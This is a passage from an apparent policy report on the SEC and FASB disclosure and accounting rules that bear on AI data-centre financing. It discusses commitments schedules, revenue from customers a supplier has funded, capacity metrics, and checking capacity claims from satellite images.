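The rule on known trends gives the staff the most freedom to question companies. They could ask a cloud company how much of its remaining performance obligations (RPO) depends on customers that cannot yet cover their own costs. Connor and colleagues point out that RPO depends on managers' judgment of whether a contract is enforceable and whether the customer can pay, and that GAAP sets no precise probability threshold. The staff could therefore also ask what the company assumed about its largest customers' future funding.

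Related-party rules don't cover every deal between companies with financial ties. The SEC requires disclosure of deals above $120,000 with directors, executives, their close relatives and holders of more than 5 percent of the voting shares. GAAP adds other parties, including companies over which the reporting company has significant influence. A supplier could invest $30 billion in a customer and still fall outside both definitions if the customer is so valuable that the stake is small. SEC staff can still ask about such a deal under the known-trends rule if it materially affects sales.

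When a company reports non-GAAP measures, SEC staff can ask how it calculated its run rate and whether adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, is a fair headline figure for a business that has to keep replacing its chips.

In May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that data centre financing was prompting many accounting questions from companies. Iacone (2026), in *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*, reported her view that one deal can involve several accounting topics and that investors benefit when they can see how it "ties together". York encouraged companies to consult the staff, but her remarks did not create a new rule.

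### Moves to loosen reporting

The SEC (2026) proposed letting public companies choose to report every six months instead of every quarter.

If companies reported half-yearly rather than quarterly, auditors would review one interim report a year instead of three, and investors would wait longer to see results. Had SpaceX been reporting half-yearly, investors might not have learned until early 2027 that one customer's share of its revenue had jumped to 34.5 percent. Supporters of less frequent reporting argue that it saves money and reduces pressure to meet short-term targets. The 1990s cases give the second argument some support, because Lucent, Qwest and Global Crossing all made doubtful deals as a quarter was ending, but a half-year target creates the same motive.

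The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warned that the SEC's move away from quarterly reporting would widen information gaps (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them opposed. The campaign asked people to write in, so its count measures organized opposition better than overall investor opinion.

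The SEC also proposed replacing its five categories of reporting companies with two and setting the threshold for the larger category at $2 billion. Companies below that threshold would get lighter requirements, according to *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) by the law firm Cahill. A company's category helps determine whether an auditor must test its internal controls, so the change would probably exempt more companies from that test. This is a concern because most of the AI companies accused of inventing revenue have been small. Cahill wrote on 1 September that the rules were widely expected to be final soon.

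SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the rules for disclosure outside the financial statements now produce a mass of immaterial information along with what investors need. In *SEC's proxy overhaul comes in waves* (2026), the CHRO Association expected a proposal in the autumn to streamline disclosure for the largest companies. Atkins is right that long reports can make important facts hard to find, but a standard table would make Anthropic's scattered commitments easier to find than a shorter list of requirements would.

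Some of the other ideas would hardly affect AI deals. Big Law Reporter's *SEC seeks feedback on proposed changes to company disclosure requirements* says Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested a higher threshold for reporting transactions with related persons. An investment worth billions would still exceed the threshold if it rose from $120,000 to $1 million.

### FASB's projects

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, has taken small steps on AI accounting. In November 2025, its investor advisers discussed longer equipment lives, technology leases and circular AI deals, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026). In April 2026, its chair added a research project on data centres and their financing. CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026) named the depreciation period for servers as a possible focus. This project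 does not change any company's accounts, but FASB has also started narrower projects that could.

One proposed accounting change concerns payments a seller makes to its customer's customer. In June, a FASB task force considered treating every such payment as a possible reduction in revenue and unanimously chose a narrower rule. Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026) explains that the rule would apply if the seller had promised its direct customer, openly or by implication, that it would make the payment, or if the payment was really a price cut that the direct customer had reason to expect. FASB agreed in August and told its staff to draft the change, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting* (2026).

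If a chip maker persuades a cloud company to buy chips by promising to fund the developer that will rent them, the new rule should cover that promise. But the task force did not reconsider how to judge what the seller receives in return, so if the chip maker buys the developer's shares at fair value, its revenue would probably still be unchanged.

Another change could require suppliers to disclose more about their stakes in customers. Companies generally presume that they lack significant influence over a business if they own less than 20 percent of it. FASB plans to remove that presumption, according to Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes*. A supplier that owned less than 20 percent of a customer but had significant influence over it would normally have to treat the customer as a related party under GAAP and disclose material sales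 to it. The supplier would also record its share of the customer's profits or losses, unless it chose to report the stake at fair value. The change may not affect Nvidia's stakes, because investing in a company does not by itself prove influence over its decisions.

FASB has finalized its rule on shares and warrants given to customers. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB updates guidance on share-based consideration*. When warrants depend on how much the customer buys, the seller has to estimate how many the customer will earn. A seller that expects a customer to earn half the warrants subtracts half their value from revenue as it makes the sales.

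Accounting rules for electricity contracts may be loosened. A 20-year contract can count as a derivative, and the buyer must then record changes in its value in profit every quarter unless it expects to take delivery of the power. Data centre companies struggle to show that they will, because a building may open late or need less electricity than planned. The task force suggested requiring delivery of either 90 percent of the power, with some cash settlements allowed, or 70 percent, which would let a company settle the other 30 percent in cash and still avoid revaluing the contract. It also wanted better disclosure of key terms, which would help investors because no specific disclosure rule covers these contracts, as CFO Dive reported. A company that keeps selling back its electricity may have overestimated demand.

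Foreign authorities have mostly treated the AI build-out as a risk to financial stability. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI companies' growing use of debt could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. The warning was about the size of the debts and how they are connected, not about false accounts.

### A dated schedule of commitments

Companies disclose large lease and purchase commitments across different notes in their filings. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) counts about $1.3 trillion of leases that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed but that have not started. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) finds that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count purchase commitments differently, so adding their figures together can mislead.

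A schedule could put leases, services and equipment purchases in one place and show which payments the company could avoid. This is an example for an imaginary developer:

| $ billion due | 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitments | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Contracts it can leave on 90 days' notice | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Contracts that lapse if the supplier cannot finance or build | 5 | 25 | 40 | 70 |
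| Total | 35 | 105 | 60 | 200 |

The developer might pay $35 billion in 2027, but it would owe about $22.5 billion if it gave notice on the first day of the year and the conditional contracts lapsed. A headline total of $200 billion doesn't show either figure. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* shows why exit terms matter. It describes the deals as largely impossible to cancel, but Anthropic later said that conditions or termination rights applied to almost a quarter of its larger total.

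A schedule of purchase commitments by year would cost little to prepare because finance staff already need the dates to plan payments. Totals by year would not reveal what each supplier charges, though a company with only one large supplier might need to combine some rows. GAAP already requires a similar five-year schedule for firm purchase contracts that helped the supplier finance the facilities it will use to serve the buyer. Many compute contracts may meet that description, and the SEC's staff could ask companies how they decided whether theirs do. A single table of all purchase commitments would still require an SEC rule or a voluntary standard, because the GAAP schedule leaves out other purchases.

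### Gross and net revenue

A developer could publish what customers paid for its models and what it kept after partners took their share. Investors could then compare OpenAI with Anthropic without guessing. These figures are easy to produce if the partner reports each sale to the developer. They are harder to produce when the partner sells the model as part of a larger package, since the developer may not know how much of the price was for the model.

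A developer that sells through one main partner could fairly object that publishing both totals would reveal that partner's commission to its rivals. A developer with several partners could publish a combined figure.

Since 2022, the SEC's staff has warned that presenting gross revenue when GAAP requires net revenue, or the reverse, may be misleading. An AI developer can avoid confusion by calling the gross figure "customer spending", much as travel companies report gross bookings. The SEC should confirm that it accepts a gross figure that is clearly labelled in this way. Neither the gross nor the net figure needs to replace GAAP revenue.

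### Revenue from companies the seller has funded

No current rule would reliably show investors how much of a supplier's revenue comes from customers it has funded. Companies must disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of revenue, but not who funded that customer, and related-party rules do not cover many small stakes. A supplier could report its revenue from every company in which it has invested more than a set amount, or whose debts it has guaranteed above that amount.

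A chip supplier could easily add up its direct sales to customers it has funded. Sales to those customers through cloud companies would be harder to count, because a cloud company may move its chips between users and refuse to say who the users are. The supplier could give a range for these sales and explain its assumptions. Publishing one total for all funded customers would keep the details of individual contracts confidential, unless one contract made up most of the total.

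Some customers might have bought the same chips without help, but a rising share would give investors a reason to look more closely at the customers' own income. Reporting this share would cost Nvidia little compared with the sums involved, and the information would be more useful than another estimate of its total investments.

### Contracted, powered and used capacity

If companies had to report contracted, powered and used megawatts separately, they could not present a plan as a working data centre. SEC rules already require oil companies to distinguish reserves they can produce from existing wells from those that still need substantial investment. Companies can generally count undeveloped reserves only if they plan to drill within five years. The SEC could set similar definitions for computing capacity.

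Operators already measure power, so most of the extra work would be agreeing on definitions and checking the results. A company should say whether it counts a machine as "used" when it is rented or only when it is running. Detailed figures could show rivals where an operator has spare machines and might cut prices, but a quarterly total for the whole company would reveal much less. Existing rules do not ensure that such figures are disclosed and checked. Auditors normally read those in an annual report for consistency with the accounts but do not audit them.

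Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their capacity and electricity use every year. The public database gives only combined figures. This compromise keeps each site's data confidential, but investors cannot use the database to check one company's claims.

### Private companies

If these proposals applied only to SEC filings, none would cover OpenAI until it goes public, but regulators could still get information about it from its publicly traded suppliers. The SEC's staff has long told real estate companies to provide financial statements for a tenant that rents a large share of their property and pays the property's running costs. The staff could ask for similar information from data centre owners that depend on one private AI developer. Investors in the landlord need to know whether the tenant can pay,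 even if the two companies have agreed to a confidentiality clause.

Congress could require very large private companies to publish accounts. Britain already requires this of most limited companies, and private ones usually have nine months after their financial year ends to file. Publishing would cost little for an AI developer that already has audited accounts. But competitors would learn more about its margins, and accounts published nine months after year-end would be of limited use when revenue can double in that time. A shorter report on debts, commitments and revenue would give suppliers' investors much of what they need.

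### Estimating capacity from outside

Outsiders can check some claims about capacity without the company's help. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how much power it can use. Epoch AI estimates capacity partly by counting and measuring cooling fans in satellite images. If an image shows 200 coolers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the site can cool about 400 megawatts. If one cooler in five is a spare, the estimate falls to 320 megawatts.

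Regulators and auditors can also check permit applications, which often list the number and size of backup generators, and grid records, which show how much power a developer has requested. Power requests are weak evidence, because developers sometimes ask several utilities to supply the same project before choosing a site. Neil Osnato writes in the SiliconANGLE column that his firm has submitted comments to MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, on how planners should respond when a project's size or timing changes after they have studied it.

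Aerial photographs can show equipment that is missing from permit records. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had applied for a permit for 15. Thermal images later showed that at least 33 were giving off heat. Anyone relying on the application alone would have badly underestimated the site's power supply.

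Construction costs provide another check on a company's reported spending. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that rate, a new 500-megawatt campus should have cost about $20 billion. If its operator has spent only $5 billion, a landlord may own the buildings or a customer may have supplied the chips. An analyst should be able to find the other $15 billion in another party's accounts, or at least learn who paid it.

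Outside estimates based on satellite images are best for testing claims that a building exists and has enough power to operate. The images cannot show who rents the chips, how much they are used or whether the customer can pay. They may also be months old, and cooling equipment may be installed before the chips arrive. If the images differ greatly from the asset register, an auditor has reason to visit the site.
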